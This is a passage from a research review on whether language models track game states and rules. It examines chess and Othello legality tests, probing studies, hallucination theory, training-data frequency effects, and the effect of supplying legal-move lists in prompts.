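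Harang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the opening moves of 10,000 real chess games and asked for the resulting positions in FEN notation. After five moves, about 60% of four-move sequences from its predicted positions were legal in the true ones. After 50 moves, about 1.5% were. If each move in a sequence had the same chance of being legal, that chance would have fallen from about 88% to 35%. But the 60% average could also mean that GPT-4o got 60% of the boards exactly right and the rest so wrong that none of the sequences from them were legal.

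Across all games, the new measure agreed quite well with edit distance (rank correlation 0.69), but in the longest games the two were almost uncorrelated. The choice of measure therefore matters most in long games, where models have the most trouble.

A model that writes a poor FEN may still have tracked the pieces correctly and made its mistake in writing the notation. The researchers also acknowledge that a different prompt could change the results substantially. The measure is most useful for comparing positions that the same model produces from the same prompt.

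### Positions that cannot occur

A model that reads a chess position properly should notice if it is illegal. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this with 500 illegal positions. Some had two white kings or no black king, while others had a pawn on the first row or far too many pawns. The prompt told each model to check the position and to return no evaluation if it was illegal.

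Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 96.0% of the positions, GPT-5.1 90.0%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 79.2%, Kimi K2 Turbo 74.0%, Grok 4.1 Fast 55.6% and DeepSeek Chat 44.2%. Kimi's figure would be 80.6% without the requests that failed for technical reasons. Only Gemini reasoned before answering, which may have helped, but GPT-5.1 did nearly as well without it.

These rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often the same models reject legal positions. Another part of the study provides some evidence. The researchers rotated legal positions without pawns by 180 degrees, keeping the colours of the pieces. The rotated positions are also legal, but the model called them illegal or impossible in 1,324 of 3,000 cases (44%). In 818 of those answers, it gave the reason that one side had more than one king, although every position had exactly one king of each colour.

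The problem is clearest with Grok 4.1 Fast, which rejected just over half of the impossible positions but also declined to evaluate at least one of the two legal positions in 77% of the rotated pairs. Its rejections are therefore very weak evidence of whether a position is legal.

The false reports of extra kings are state errors, since the models described pieces that weren't there. White's pieces usually appear near the end of a FEN, but in 444 of the 500 rotated positions, the white king was on one of the first two rows listed. The researchers suggest that the models fitted these unfamiliar strings to the usual layout. If so, they guessed from typical games even though they had been given the true position.

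Rotation may not be the only cause. The positions were already unusual, because they came from random play and the researchers had removed all the pawns. Even so, the models withheld an evaluation for only 355 of the original positions, compared with 1,367 after rotation.

### The board inside OthelloGPT

All of these tests rely on what a model writes. To find out whether a network represents a game's position internally, researchers have mostly studied small models trained on a single game. The best-known is OthelloGPT, which Kenneth Li and colleagues presented in 2023. It has 25 million parameters and was trained only on lists of moves from 20 million random Othello games, without being given a board or the rules.

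The original researchers and several later groups showed that probes can read the board from OthelloGPT's activations. *From States to Dynamics* (November 2026) reports that a probe classifies squares as empty, the player to move's or the opponent's with 99.4% accuracy. If the errors are independent, about one board in three still has at least one wrong square. Because the games are random, the probe can't get this accuracy from knowledge of typical positions, so the network must have computed something that depends on the particular moves of the game.

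When researchers also edited the model's internal representation of the board, its next move changed. This is much stronger evidence than the probe alone, because it shows that the model's predictions depend on that representation.

The November 2026 study examines whether the activations also reflect the rules. In Othello, a player must place a disc on an empty square and trap a line of the opponent's discs between that disc and another of the player's discs. The study distinguishes three kinds of illegal move: placing a disc on an occupied square, placing one on an empty square where it traps nothing, and making a move that would be legal only for the opponent.

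To compare the three kinds of illegal move, the researchers took games up to a certain move and replaced that move with an illegal one of each kind, leaving everything before it unchanged. They then trained probes on the model's activations at that move. One probe distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy, where chance would be 50%. Another classified moves as legal or as one of the three kinds of violation with 78% accuracy, where chance would be 25%. It was least accurate on occupied squares.

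The researchers also tried to detect illegal moves without training a probe on labelled examples. They measured how far the activations shifted from one move to the next, and the shifts tended to be smaller after an illegal move. A randomly chosen illegal move produced a smaller shift than a randomly chosen legal one about 68% of the time. A more elaborate version of the method ranked such pairs correctly 75% of the time. Neither version is reliable enough to use as an alarm, since the simpler one wrongly flagged 37% of legal moves at the threshold they chose.

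These results show that OthelloGPT responds differently to different kinds of illegal move when someone else inserts them. They don't explain why it makes illegal moves itself, which it did at least once in 11.5% of 1,000 games it generated. The three classes also don't separate state errors from rule errors, because a model that plays on an occupied square may just have lost track of the disc there. Repeating the experiment on the model's own illegal moves, with a board probe to check what was on the square, could help separate the two.

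### When a readable board isn't a used one

Balogh and Jelasity used a probe to read the board from their small chess models, but the models mostly did not use that board to choose moves. Some of the evidence comes from an opponent they built, which chose whichever legal move made the probe's reading least accurate. If a model relied on the board that the probe reads, this opponent should have been good at provoking illegal moves. But for all 12 models trained on random games, it was less effective than playing random legal moves.

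They also checked whether the illegal moves that this opponent did provoke would have been legal on the board that the probe had read from the model's activations. For the ordinary model trained on 16 million human games, 19% of those moves would have been. In the other 81%, the model played the move even though its activations contained enough information to rule it out.

One weakness of this experiment is that the probes read only the final layer of each network. A model could use a representation of the board in an earlier layer to choose its move, and what remains in the final layer might be a by-product. Editing the earlier layers, as in the OthelloGPT work, would better test whether these chess models use such a representation at all.

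Vafa and colleagues took another approach, which doesn't require access to activations. If two sequences of moves lead to the same position, the same continuations are legal, so a model that tracks the position should allow the same continuations after both. They call this test *compression*. A second test, *distinction*, checks whether the model allows different continuations in positions where the legal continuations differ.

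Their clearest example is a model trained on taxi routes in Manhattan. It almost always chose a legal next turn, and a probe could decode the current intersection from its activations with 91% accuracy. But the model didn't use this location information consistently. It passed the compression test in only 10% of cases, and when the researchers forced a detour at 10% of turns, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 8%.

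Vafa and colleagues also tested two versions of OthelloGPT, one trained on random games and one on championship games. Both nearly always predicted legal next moves. The random-game version passed the compression test 98% of the time, while the championship version essentially never passed it. When the researchers replaced 10% of the moves with other legal ones, the random-game version completed 97% of its games without an illegal move, and the championship version did so in 5%.

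The compression score of zero probably exaggerates how badly the championship model tracked the board. The test counts a move as allowed only if the model gives it a probability above 1%, and a model trained on expert play may give a bad but legal move less than that. The test also fails a model for a single disagreement in 30 sampled continuations. Neither problem with the test explains the model's collapse when a few moves were replaced, which is much better evidence that it was relying on familiar sequences.

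General-purpose models can have the same problem. In the same study, GPT-4 solved every puzzle in a set about seating three people, but it passed the compression test in only 21% of cases. In the other cases, it accepted a further statement after one set of clues and rejected it after another set that left the same seating arrangements possible.

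## How training-data frequency relates to rule errors

Larger models, like the championship version of OthelloGPT, may rely on familiar patterns and get rules wrong where their training text has few relevant examples. This is hard to test because developers rarely publish that text. Researchers have to estimate frequency from a proxy, such as the number of recorded chess games that reach a position. They also have to decide which kind of frequency to measure, since the term can mean at least four things.

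| What is common or rare | Example | Errors we would expect |
|---|---|---|
| The game | People have written far more about Pokémon Red than about any fan-made Pokémon game | Errors on all sorts of rules in the rare game |
| The single rule | Players mention that Water beats Fire more often than that Bug beats Psychic | Errors on the same few rules in every battle |
| The position | Many chess games share an opening, but few share a position at move 30 | Errors in unusual positions, whichever rule applies |
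| A competing variant | The thirsty guard wants a drink in Pokémon Blue and TEA in the remakes | Errors that match the more common version |

A game can be common by one of these measures and rare by another. Chess is heavily documented, but most positions in the middle of a long game have never occurred before.

When a game has variants with different rules, more training text about one variant can make a model worse at another. A page about the Pokémon remakes, for example, may make a model more likely to look for TEA, an item from the remakes, in Pokémon Blue. So we need to count both how often the training text states a rule and how often it states a rival rule in similar words.

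### Facts that appear once

The best-known theory of frequency and hallucination concerns facts with no pattern, such as birthdays. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, assume that each question has one right answer, picked at random from the possible ones, so that knowing one answer is no help with any other. The training text consists of N examples, each of which gives the right answer to a question or "I don't know". The *singleton rate*, s, is the number of questions that the text answers exactly once, divided by N. They prove that, with probability of at least 99%,

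error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here m is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model produces any of the answers to which it gives more than a certain probability and how often the training text produces any of those same answers. Ordinary pretraining tends to make δ small.

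The theorem builds on an estimate by Alan Turing. Suppose a collector buys 100 random trading cards and finds 20 designs that came up exactly once. The chance that the next card's design will be new to the collector is then about 20%. In the same way, if many facts appear only once in the training text, many others probably never appear, and a model can only guess at those. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a model will get a fact wrong because it saw that fact only once.

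Suppose the training text contains ten million statements about birthdays, 20% of them are singletons, and the model is perfectly calibrated. Each birthday has 364 possible wrong answers, so the error rate is at least 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.042, or about 15%.

This result applies to a base model, before the further training that turns it into an assistant. That training can teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks discourage this by giving "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. The error rate is also an average that weights questions by how often they appear in the training text, so a test that asks about every cell of a type chart once gives rare questions much more weight than that average does.

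The bound is useless for the type chart. Each cell has only three wrong answers, so the second term alone subtracts two thirds. The third term is greater than 1 until N reaches about 8,000, and by then the 324 cells can make up at most 4% of the statements. The right-hand side is therefore negative for every N, so the bound allows a model that makes no errors. The theory may still be right that models guess at cells they never saw, but we can't use the formula to estimate how often.

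### Rules that follow from other rules

The theorem assumes that the answers are independent, so it also doesn't cover a rule that a model can work out from other rules. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which presents an earlier version of the theory, similarly distinguishes arbitrary facts from those that someone can determine systematically.

For example, a creature with two types can have any of 153 pairs. With 18 types of attack, that makes 2,754 combinations, some of which may never appear in the training text. But a model that knows the 324 cells of the type chart can calculate the result for any combination, however rare, by multiplying two numbers. If it gets one wrong, the cause is a wrong cell or an inference error.

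The same is true of legal moves in chess, because the rules and the position determine which moves are legal even when the position is new. Kalai and colleagues treat errors of this kind separately, as the result of a poor model, a hard computation or a question unlike those in training. Their example is counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

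Thinking can help a model combine things it knows, but it can't supply an arbitrary fact that was never in the training text. If an error in a game disappears when the model has time to think, a missing rule probably didn't cause it.

### When one version crowds out another

Kalai and colleagues' theorem does not account for competition between similar facts. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this competition in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* by training models from scratch on made-up strings of tokens. Each dataset had two kinds of statement that shared most of their tokens but ended differently, and one kind was 2 to 100 times as common as the other.

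They measured how often a model gave the common ending where the rare one was correct, divided by how often it gave the common ending where that was correct. This relative error rate, R, followed a logarithmic law:

R = α log(P/P₀)

P is the ratio of common to rare statements, and α and P₀ are constants. Raising the ratio from 2:1 to 10:1 therefore adds as much to the error rate as raising it from 10:1 to 50:1. Because the researchers set the ratio themselves, the result is good evidence that a common statement can cause errors on a rarer one, even when every statement in the training data is true.

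Errors also increased when the distinguishing words made up a smaller share of the prompt. This might help explain the TEA case, where the words "Pokémon Blue" were a tiny part of a long prompt. However, Zhang and colleagues didn't test games, and nobody knows whether their law holds for prompts that long.

They also found that, among models of up to 13 billion parameters, larger ones showed more overshadowing. That trend does not necessarily extend to the largest models. In *GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 correctly recalls that the guards in Pokémon Red want a drink, not the TEA they want in the remakes.

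Small models don't always give the most common version either. *The Brave Wanderer*, a hobbyist's account of models playing Pokémon, reports that qwen3.8-27b named the three starting creatures of FireRed as Chikorita, Totodile and Treecko. These come from two later generations than the correct three, Bulbasaur, Charmander and Squirtle, which people have surely written about at least as much. This is only one answer, but it looks more like confusion between games than a popular fact replacing a rare one.

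### Chess positions from common to random

The most detailed study of position frequency is Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, first released in January 2026 and later revised. They made three sets of 500 positions:

- **Common:** opening positions that occur at least 1,000 times in the Lichess Masters database, which holds more than 2.7 million games between strong players.
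- **Near:** positions after ten random legal moves by each side, provided that the database doesn't contain them.
- **Random:** both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares, again with no match in the database.

Each prompt gave the position in FEN and asked for the best move in both SAN and UCI, with a reason of at most three sentences. The table shows the percentage of illegal moves. The GPT figures use the UCI answers and the other two use the SAN answers.

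| Model and setting | Common | Near | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8 | 82.4 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4o | 14.4 | 28.0 | 67.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0 | 21.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, lowest setting | 0.2 | 8.2 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, thinking off | 2.2 | 17.0 | 72.0 |

The researchers collected the GPT answers in September and October 2025 and the others in March 2026, so none of these results come from late-2026 models.

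The database count can explain only part of this pattern. Near and random positions both have a count of zero, yet Gemini's error rate was six times as high on the random ones. Pleiss and colleagues attribute this to the "density of relevant priors", roughly how much a position resembles those in the training text. Their explanation is reasonable, but they didn't measure the resemblance, so the difference could have other causes.

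With reasoning at the moderate setting, GPT-5 made no illegal moves in near positions, and its illegal-move rate in random positions fell from 65.0% to 12.4%. It used an average of about 3,400 tokens on common positions and 17,000 on random ones. A model that didn't know how the pieces move could hardly improve this much just by reasoning for longer.

Pleiss and colleagues, however, conclude that reasoning mainly amplifies memorization, partly because the ratio between GPT-5's average loss on random and common positions grew from about 16 to 25. They measure loss in hundredths of a pawn and count an illegal move as 1,000. But the ratio grew because the loss on common positions fell close to zero. The difference between the two losses shrank from about 800 to under 300. If reasoning only helped models remember, it shouldn't help nearly this much on boards no one has seen.

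### Should legality depend on familiarity?

Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves their most robust evidence of a failure to generalize. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. The rules of chess are the same in every position.
2. Checking whether a move is legal takes a limited number of steps and is no harder on a random board.
3. A player who has learned the rules might therefore be slower in an unfamiliar position, but shouldn't make more illegal moves.
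4. The models made many more illegal moves in unfamiliar positions.
5. So the models don't reliably apply the rules outside familiar positions.

They support the claim about slower but accurate play with an experiment on people. Novices and experts looked for double checks on boards that showed the pieces as either the usual symbols or letters. The letters slowed them down, but both groups still made errors less than 1% of the time. This is only indirect support, since an unfamiliar notation isn't the same as an unfamiliar position, and nobody has given the 500 random boards to human players.

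The weakest premise is that random boards are no harder than near or common positions. The side to move is in check in 54.0% of random boards, compared with 3.4% of near positions and 0.4% of common ones. A player in check must get out of it immediately, which rules out most moves that would otherwise be legal.

A model that played perfectly except that it never detected a check would make illegal moves in at most 0.4% of common positions, 3.4% of near ones and 54.0% of random ones. Those rates are close to Gemini's 0.2%, 8.2% and 51.6%. This hypothetical model would miss every check in all three groups, so its error rate would rise only because checks occur more often on random boards.

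Checks account for much of the observed pattern. Depending on the model, between 57% and 97% of the illegal moves on random boards came when the side to move was in check. At moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made an illegal move on 21.9% of random boards with a check and 0.9% of those without one. But checks don't explain all of it, because among positions without a check, GPT-4o's illegal-move rate still rose from 32.7% in the near set to 51.7% in the random set, and the other models at their lowest settings also did worse on random boards.

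The models may also have misread the position. In one random position, White has a pawn on b7 and is in check. GPT-3.5 ignored the check and tried to promote the pawn, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning ignored it and tried to capture with a knight. GPT-4o tried to move from b7 to g7, along the row. It is at least as likely that GPT-4o mistook the pawn for a rook as that it invented a rule about pawns.

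FEN could make such state errors more likely on random boards. A model reads text in tokens, and a familiar row may correspond to tokens it has often seen together, while an unusual one breaks into unfamiliar fragments. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but didn't test another board format. They argue that a model with a general grasp of chess should be able to read the board one character at a time. Perhaps it should, but a model that can't do this is failing to read the state, which is little evidence of whether it has the right rules.

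Some of Claude's recorded illegal moves were answers that couldn't be read as moves. These made up 14.4% of its answers overall, mostly because it began to reason in plain text and hit a limit of 1,024 tokens. This happened on 200 of the 500 random boards, one near position and no common ones. These unfinished answers account for more than half of Claude's recorded illegal moves on random boards, and leaving them out lowers its illegal-move rate there from 72.0% to 54.3%.

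Pleiss and colleagues count these as failures because the prompt asked for only the required format. That is fair for a test of instruction following, but in a study of rules they are format errors. The remaining 54.3% isn't a clean estimate either, because Claude may have run out of room on the hardest boards, but it is still far above the 2.2% on common positions.

The models often failed to produce legal moves on strange boards when they had little room to reason, and unfamiliarity probably contributed. But the study doesn't show that the models had the rules wrong, or that the rarity of the positions caused the errors. Pleiss and colleagues say they can't claim a causal effect because their three sets of positions also differ in material, pawn structure and number of legal moves.

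A better test would match common and rare positions on these features and on whether there is a check. Researchers would also ask the model what is on the relevant squares before attributing an error to the rules. HalluWorld's results suggest that the gap between common and rare positions may be small for newer models with thinking, since GPT-5.5 made one error in about 350 questions on positions reached by random moves.

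### Removing positions from the training data

Researchers who train their own chess models know what was in the data. For *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) started with about 528 million positions, each labelled with a strong move. They removed the roughly 2.5 million in which a side had more pieces of some type than it starts with, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour, and trained a model with 270 million parameters on the rest. The model received a FEN and returned a move, and nothing prevented it from choosing an illegal one.

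All the model's moves were legal on familiar kinds of position. The share was 97.2% on boards with extra pieces and 97.6% on boards with same-coloured bishops. The model made legal moves from about 96 to 97% of starting positions with the back-row pieces shuffled. In the most extreme test, where White had up to 15 knights and four rooks against a lone king, 90.2% of its moves were legal.

This is much better evidence about position frequency than a database count, because the researchers know that the model never saw these kinds of board in training. The illegal-move rate rose from zero to about 3% in most tests with these unseen boards, and to 10% in the strangest one. In the test with many knights, the model chose the chess program Stockfish's preferred move only 2% of the time, so the rules carried over to the new positions far better than the strategy did.

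A specialist trained on half a billion chess positions may generalize better than a model that picked up chess from the web. Training a second copy with the unusual positions left in would help show how much of the 3% or 10% is due to their absence, since some of it could come from the boards being harder. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that this kind of network can only apply rules to positions like those it has seen.

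Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion with much smaller models of 25 million parameters. On a set of new checkmate puzzles, a model trained on 13.3 million puzzle positions made legal moves 98.5% of the time, while one trained on positions from games between chess programs did so 28.3% of the time. Tang takes this as evidence that the kind of position in the training data is a dominant factor.

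But the model trained on games had only 54,681 different positions in its training data, about 1/240 as many, and a twentieth as much text. It may not have had enough examples to learn the rules. Feldman and Bucchiarone's GPT-2 models made far more illegal moves when they trained on fewer games of the same kind, so quantity alone can have a large effect. Training on 54,681 puzzle positions would show how much the kind of position matters.

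### Fan-made Pokémon games

Ashok and colleagues compared games instead of positions. For their September 2026 benchmark, they wrote 100 short questions about each of four Pokémon games. Red and Crystal are official games with decades of guides and discussion. Brown and Prism are fan-made modifications of Red and Crystal, and much less has been written about them. A typical question is which badge a gym leader awards or which item moves an obstacle.

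The researchers sent each question in a separate request that contained only the question and the name of the game. The table shows the percentage of fully correct answers.

| Game | GPT-5.6-sol | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red (official) | 100 | 97 | 92 | 60 |
| Crystal (official) | 100 | 93 | 94 | 61 |
| Brown (fan-made) | 29 | 8 | 13 | 8 |
| Prism (fan-made) | 29 | 16 | 15 | 16 |

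These gaps are far too large to be chance. The most natural explanation is that the models' training data contained plenty about the official games and very little about the fan-made ones. The questions may not be equally hard, since the researchers wrote the Brown questions from their own playthrough and notes, and the others from published walkthroughs, but difficulty alone is very unlikely to explain a drop from 100% to 29%.

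These facts fit Kalai and colleagues' theory much better than chess moves do. Nobody can work out from general principles that the player gets a Larvitar in Prism's Acqua Mines, and there are many plausible wrong answers. Under the theory, a base model should invent many answers. The published scores don't show whether these models invented any, because the researchers graded each answer as right, partially right or wrong, with no separate grade for "I don't know".

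These scores are therefore a risky way to compare how much the models hallucinate. Claude Opus 5 did worse on Brown than the cheaper Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, but it may have known just as much and admitted ignorance more often. For a study of invented rules, whether a model admits ignorance or gives a wrong answer matters more than how many answers it gets right.

The questions are also mostly about places, characters and items. They don't cover the type chart, which both fan-made games change. Brown adds a Wood type, and Prism adds Gas and Sound. So the check shows that models' knowledge of a game depends heavily on how well documented the game is, but it doesn't measure how often they get the rules of battle wrong.

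*The Brave Wanderer* gives an example of how a model may play without a memorized guide. In 2,000 turns of FireRed, Claude Fable 5 won its first badge. With the same software and number of turns, it got only halfway through the first mission of a fan-made game about Team Rocket. The author points out that the second game also has a harder map, so this single comparison can't show how much the missing knowledge mattered.

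### A card game with hidden cards

*Cards Against Contamination* (Alrashed, Wang and Orabona, 2026) introduces TCG-Bench, a new card game designed to keep memorized strategies out of the test. The researchers publish the general rules but keep the 30 test cards private. If the cards leak, the researchers can replace them without changing the rest of the game.

TCG-Bench's prompts contain the rules, the card texts and the available moves, so models don't need to remember any of them. If a model chooses an illegal move or uses the wrong format, the program plays a random legal move instead. The benchmark therefore measures how well models play, and a low win rate isn't evidence that they invented rules.

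The most relevant result comes from a small training experiment by Alrashed and colleagues. SmolLM3-3B won 16% of its games against a simple opponent that simulates five random games for each possible move. After they trained it further on 2,000 examples from the game, mixed with 8,000 general ones, it won 30%. This is causal evidence because they changed the training themselves, but it's hard to tell what the model learned.

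The trained model may have learned strategy or just how to put its move between the required markers. The effect of format can be as large as the whole improvement. Against a weaker opponent, Qwen3-235B's win rate rose from about 20% to 33% when the program accepted moves anywhere in its reply. Training another copy on 10,000 general examples, and reporting how often each version triggered a random move, would help separate gains in strategy from gains in formatting.

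### Unfamiliar rules in the prompt

The renaming experiment is evidence that rarity alone does not cause rule errors. If it did, models should struggle with any unfamiliar game, even when the prompt supplies the rules, but Gemini 2.5 Pro could often follow a game whose every term was gibberish.

*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* reports similar results for its three full-sized versions of checkers. In one set of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave exactly the right state 95% of the time in ordinary checkers, 90% with compulsory jumps and 95% with new goals. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 25%, 5% and 30%. Neither model did worse with new goals than in the ordinary game.

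This isn't a very demanding test of unfamiliarity. A change in how a player wins may not affect the board after a move. Compulsory jumps are standard in checkers, so the version that requires them may be the more familiar one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of zero on the small checkers games shows that a peculiarity in the rules can matter far more than how common the game is.

Progress on ARC-AGI-3, whose designers made its games for the test, is stronger evidence. When it came out in 2026, the best models scored below 1%, according to Pleiss and colleagues. By September, Ashok and colleagues had reported a score of 99.9%. Whatever held the earlier models back, it was possible to do well without guides to these games.

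Ashok and colleagues point out that those games are simpler than Pokémon and show the player everything at once. A player can also experiment in them, whereas a model answering a question about Prism's type chart can rely only on its memory. Rarity should matter most when a fact is arbitrary and the model can't look it up or discover it.

### The missing count for the type chart

The evidence is uneven across the four frequencies. For the frequency of the game itself, documentation correlates strongly with knowledge in large models, and small chess models make more illegal moves when they train on less text. For the frequency of a competing variant, Zhang and colleagues have causal evidence from artificial statements but none from games. For the frequency of the position, the evidence from large models is a correlation with serious confounds, and the best controlled evidence suggests a fairly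 small effect on whether moves are legal.

The frequency of individual rules is the least studied of the four. No one seems to have counted how often the rule in each of the type chart's 324 cells appears in a model's training text and compared those counts with the model's errors.

Even then, a simple correlation could be misleading. In the 2024 test, GPT-4 got 91% of the standard-damage cells right, 73% of the double-damage cells and 52% of the half-damage cells. Players have little reason to write that an attack does standard damage, so the standard-damage cells may well have the fewest mentions. GPT-4 could still get them right most often just by defaulting to "standard". Higher frequency might then appear to reduce accuracy, even if each extra mention helps.

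The comparison should therefore be between cells with the same value. It would need a model with public training text, such as OLMo, which Zhang and colleagues used to compare how often facts appear in the training text with the model's errors. For each cell, researchers would count correct statements, false statements, and true statements about other versions of the game, then ask the model about that cell many times. To test whether the counts cause the errors, they could train small models on invented charts and vary how often each cell appears.

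The fan-made games offer an easier first step. Adding Wood to Red's 15 types creates 31 new cells, and adding Gas and Sound to Crystal's 17 creates 72. Very few people have written about these 103 cells. An experimenter could ask current models about each one, allow "I don't know" as an answer, and count how often they make up a number.

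## Lists of legal moves: what they remove and what they leave

The easiest way to prevent most of a model's illegal moves, whatever their cause, is to list the legal ones in the prompt. The engine has already computed them, so adding the list takes almost no extra work. Illegal moves usually become rare, but it's less clear what that shows about the model's grasp of the rules.

### Hiding a weakness and fixing it

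Suppose a chess model makes illegal moves in 30% of its replies without a list and in almost none with one. At least three descriptions of the change are possible:

- The list *hides* a weakness if the illegal moves disappear, but the model answers questions about the rules and the state no better than before and still chooses poorly among the legal moves.
- The list *fixes the system* if the model and the list together reliably follow the rules.
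- The list *fixes the model* if the improvement remains after someone takes the list away. *Mixture of Masters* (2026), a study of chess language models, uses the term "intrinsic legality" for legal play that comes from the model itself.

The first two can be true at once. A tournament organiser who wants games to finish needs only a working system, but someone who plans to use the model where no program can list the permitted actions needs to know what the model can do on its own.

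A model given a list of legal moves only has to copy an item, instead of working out a legal move from the pieces' positions and the rules for how they move. Even a program with no knowledge of chess never makes an illegal move if it picks from the list at random. So once the list is in the prompt, the illegal-move rate mostly measures whether the model can copy, and no longer measures knowledge of the rules.

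With *constrained output*, the software lets the model produce only the number of a legal move, so the illegal-move rate is zero whatever the model knows. Programs that check or replace a model's moves, such as those of Lou and colleagues, can also make the rate uninformative.

### Chess with and without the list

*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful comparison. On this platform, 13 language models played more than 800 games of chess, and several played both with and without a list of legal moves. The usual prompt gave the position in FEN and the last ten moves. The researchers counted format errors separately from illegal moves and used Stockfish to check how often a model chose a "top move", one of the three best.

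Each cell gives the percentage without the list, then with it.

| Model | Format errors | Illegal moves | Top moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | 16.9 → 2.1 | 8.7 → 0.3 | 51.4 → 51.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.5 → 31.8 | 9.2 → 0.5 | 73.6 → 61.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.8 → 5.0 | 18.4 → 1.6 | 59.4 → 53.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.4 → 0.5 | 40.8 → 0.5 | 43.8 → 45.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Chess | 0.0 → 0.2 | 30.7 → 0.2 | 33.8 → 44.3 |

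The list removed nearly all the illegal moves. For Doubao, a ByteDance model, it removed even more format errors, probably because the list also shows the model which notation to use.

The top-move column is harder to interpret. It seems to count only legal moves, since OpenAI's o3 scored 78.6% even though fewer than half of its replies were legal. The figures also come from different games against different opponents, and a player that moved at random scored 40.3%.

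A second test avoids this problem by giving every model the same 1,000 positions. The random player chose a top move in 14.8% of them. Doubao chose one in 39.1% with the list and 36.0% without it, a small gain that is about what we would expect from having fewer illegal moves. The list did not improve the quality of Doubao's legal moves, of which 39% were top moves with the list and 40% without it.

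By contrast, Qwen3-8B-Chess, a small model that the researchers had trained on chess, had a top-move rate on the same positions of 40.2% with the list and 20.2% without it. The list may help a weak player find good moves it would otherwise miss. The model may also play better with prompts like those it was trained on, since the sample prompts from its training include the list.

Three stronger models found top moves slightly more often without the list, although they also made more illegal moves. GPT-4.1 went from 25.9% with the list to 29.3% without it, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 37.6% to 40.5%, and o3 from 58.7% to 62.0%. Any one of these differences could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues suggest that a list can discourage a model from analysing the position. In their example, Qwen3-235B-A22B replied with a pawn move and no reasoning when it had the list. Without the list, it compared five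 candidate moves and moved a bishop to c4, which they consider better.

But the longer answer has two errors of its own. It describes the material as equal, but White is a pawn down. It also advises against winning the pawn back with the knight, apparently because Black's queen would capture the knight, but one of Black's own pawns blocks the queen. The move in the answer was legal, so counting illegal moves would not detect either mistake.

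### The same drop with two meanings

ChessArena also includes 200 questions that give a position and a square, then ask which piece is there and what its legal moves are. These questions test the rules and the state together, and the answers suggest that the list of legal moves served different purposes for different models.

Qwen3-8B, the small model before its chess training, named the right piece 36% of the time, and only 14% of the moves it listed as legal were legal. Yet with a list of legal moves in the prompt, only 1.3% of its replies in games were illegal moves. On the 1,000 fixed positions, it made a legal move 96.2% of the time with the list and 9.8% without it. With the list, it chose the top move 13.4% of the time, about the same as random choice. The list clearly hid a weakness, although nobody repeated the questions about pieces and legal moves with the list in view.

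Doubao named the piece correctly every time, and 99.9% of the moves it listed were legal. It could evidently read a board and had learned how the pieces move, so its illegal moves without the list were probably slips or inference errors. The list therefore masked very few gaps in its knowledge of the rules. Its unchanged top-move rate does not suggest otherwise, because we would expect that of a model that has learned the rules but plays only moderately well.

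How the model gets the list can matter as much as whether it has one. In *LLM CHESS*, models normally had to request the legal moves with a command. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 73.3% against a random opponent in that setting, 86.7% when the researchers removed the command, and 93.3% when every prompt included the list. Having to use the command may have hurt o4-mini more than lacking the list did. Grok 3 Mini scored 61.7%, 36.7% and 68.3% in the same three settings, so it seemed to need the list. Each figure comes from only 30 games, which makes the smaller differences unreliable.

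### Illegal moves with the list in view

A list in the prompt doesn't force a model to use it. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPIN-Bench*, supplied the legal moves in three board games and let a model try again after an illegal move, up to ten times. In chess, Mistral 7B still made 63 illegal moves per 100 turns, Llama 3.2 3B made 50 and GPT-3.5 Turbo made 37. GPT-4o made about three, and o1-preview made none. (The paper labels these figures as percentages but prints them as fractions, such as 0.632.)

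The results for noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) suggest that something other than a poor understanding of chess explains the weaker models' illegal moves. Llama 3 70B made 41 illegal moves per 100 turns in noughts and crosses and fewer than five in chess. The figures for Claude 3.5 Haiku were 22 and fewer than two. A player of noughts and crosses only has to pick an empty square, so the difficulty of the rules can't explain why these models did worse there. They may have had trouble with the coordinates or the answer format, which SPIN-Bench doesn't count separately. All of these models are from early 2025 or before.

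### Hexfolk: a new game and only legal moves

*Legal Is Not Good* (Lucca, November 2026) is the most direct test of what happens when a model can make only legal moves. Lucca wrote a new strategy game, hexfolk, so no model could have read about it. Two players expand across an island of hexagonal tiles. Each starts with a capital city, one warrior and some money, then captures villages, trains units and researches technologies. A player wins by taking the other's capital or by having the higher score after 30 rounds.

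Lucca tested two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3B, in two ways. In the free version, the model read the rules and the state and wrote its own action. In the restricted version, it also saw a numbered list of the legal actions and could answer only with one of those numbers. Because the restricted version added both the list and the constraint on the output, the experiment can't separate their effects. An invalid answer ended the player's turn.

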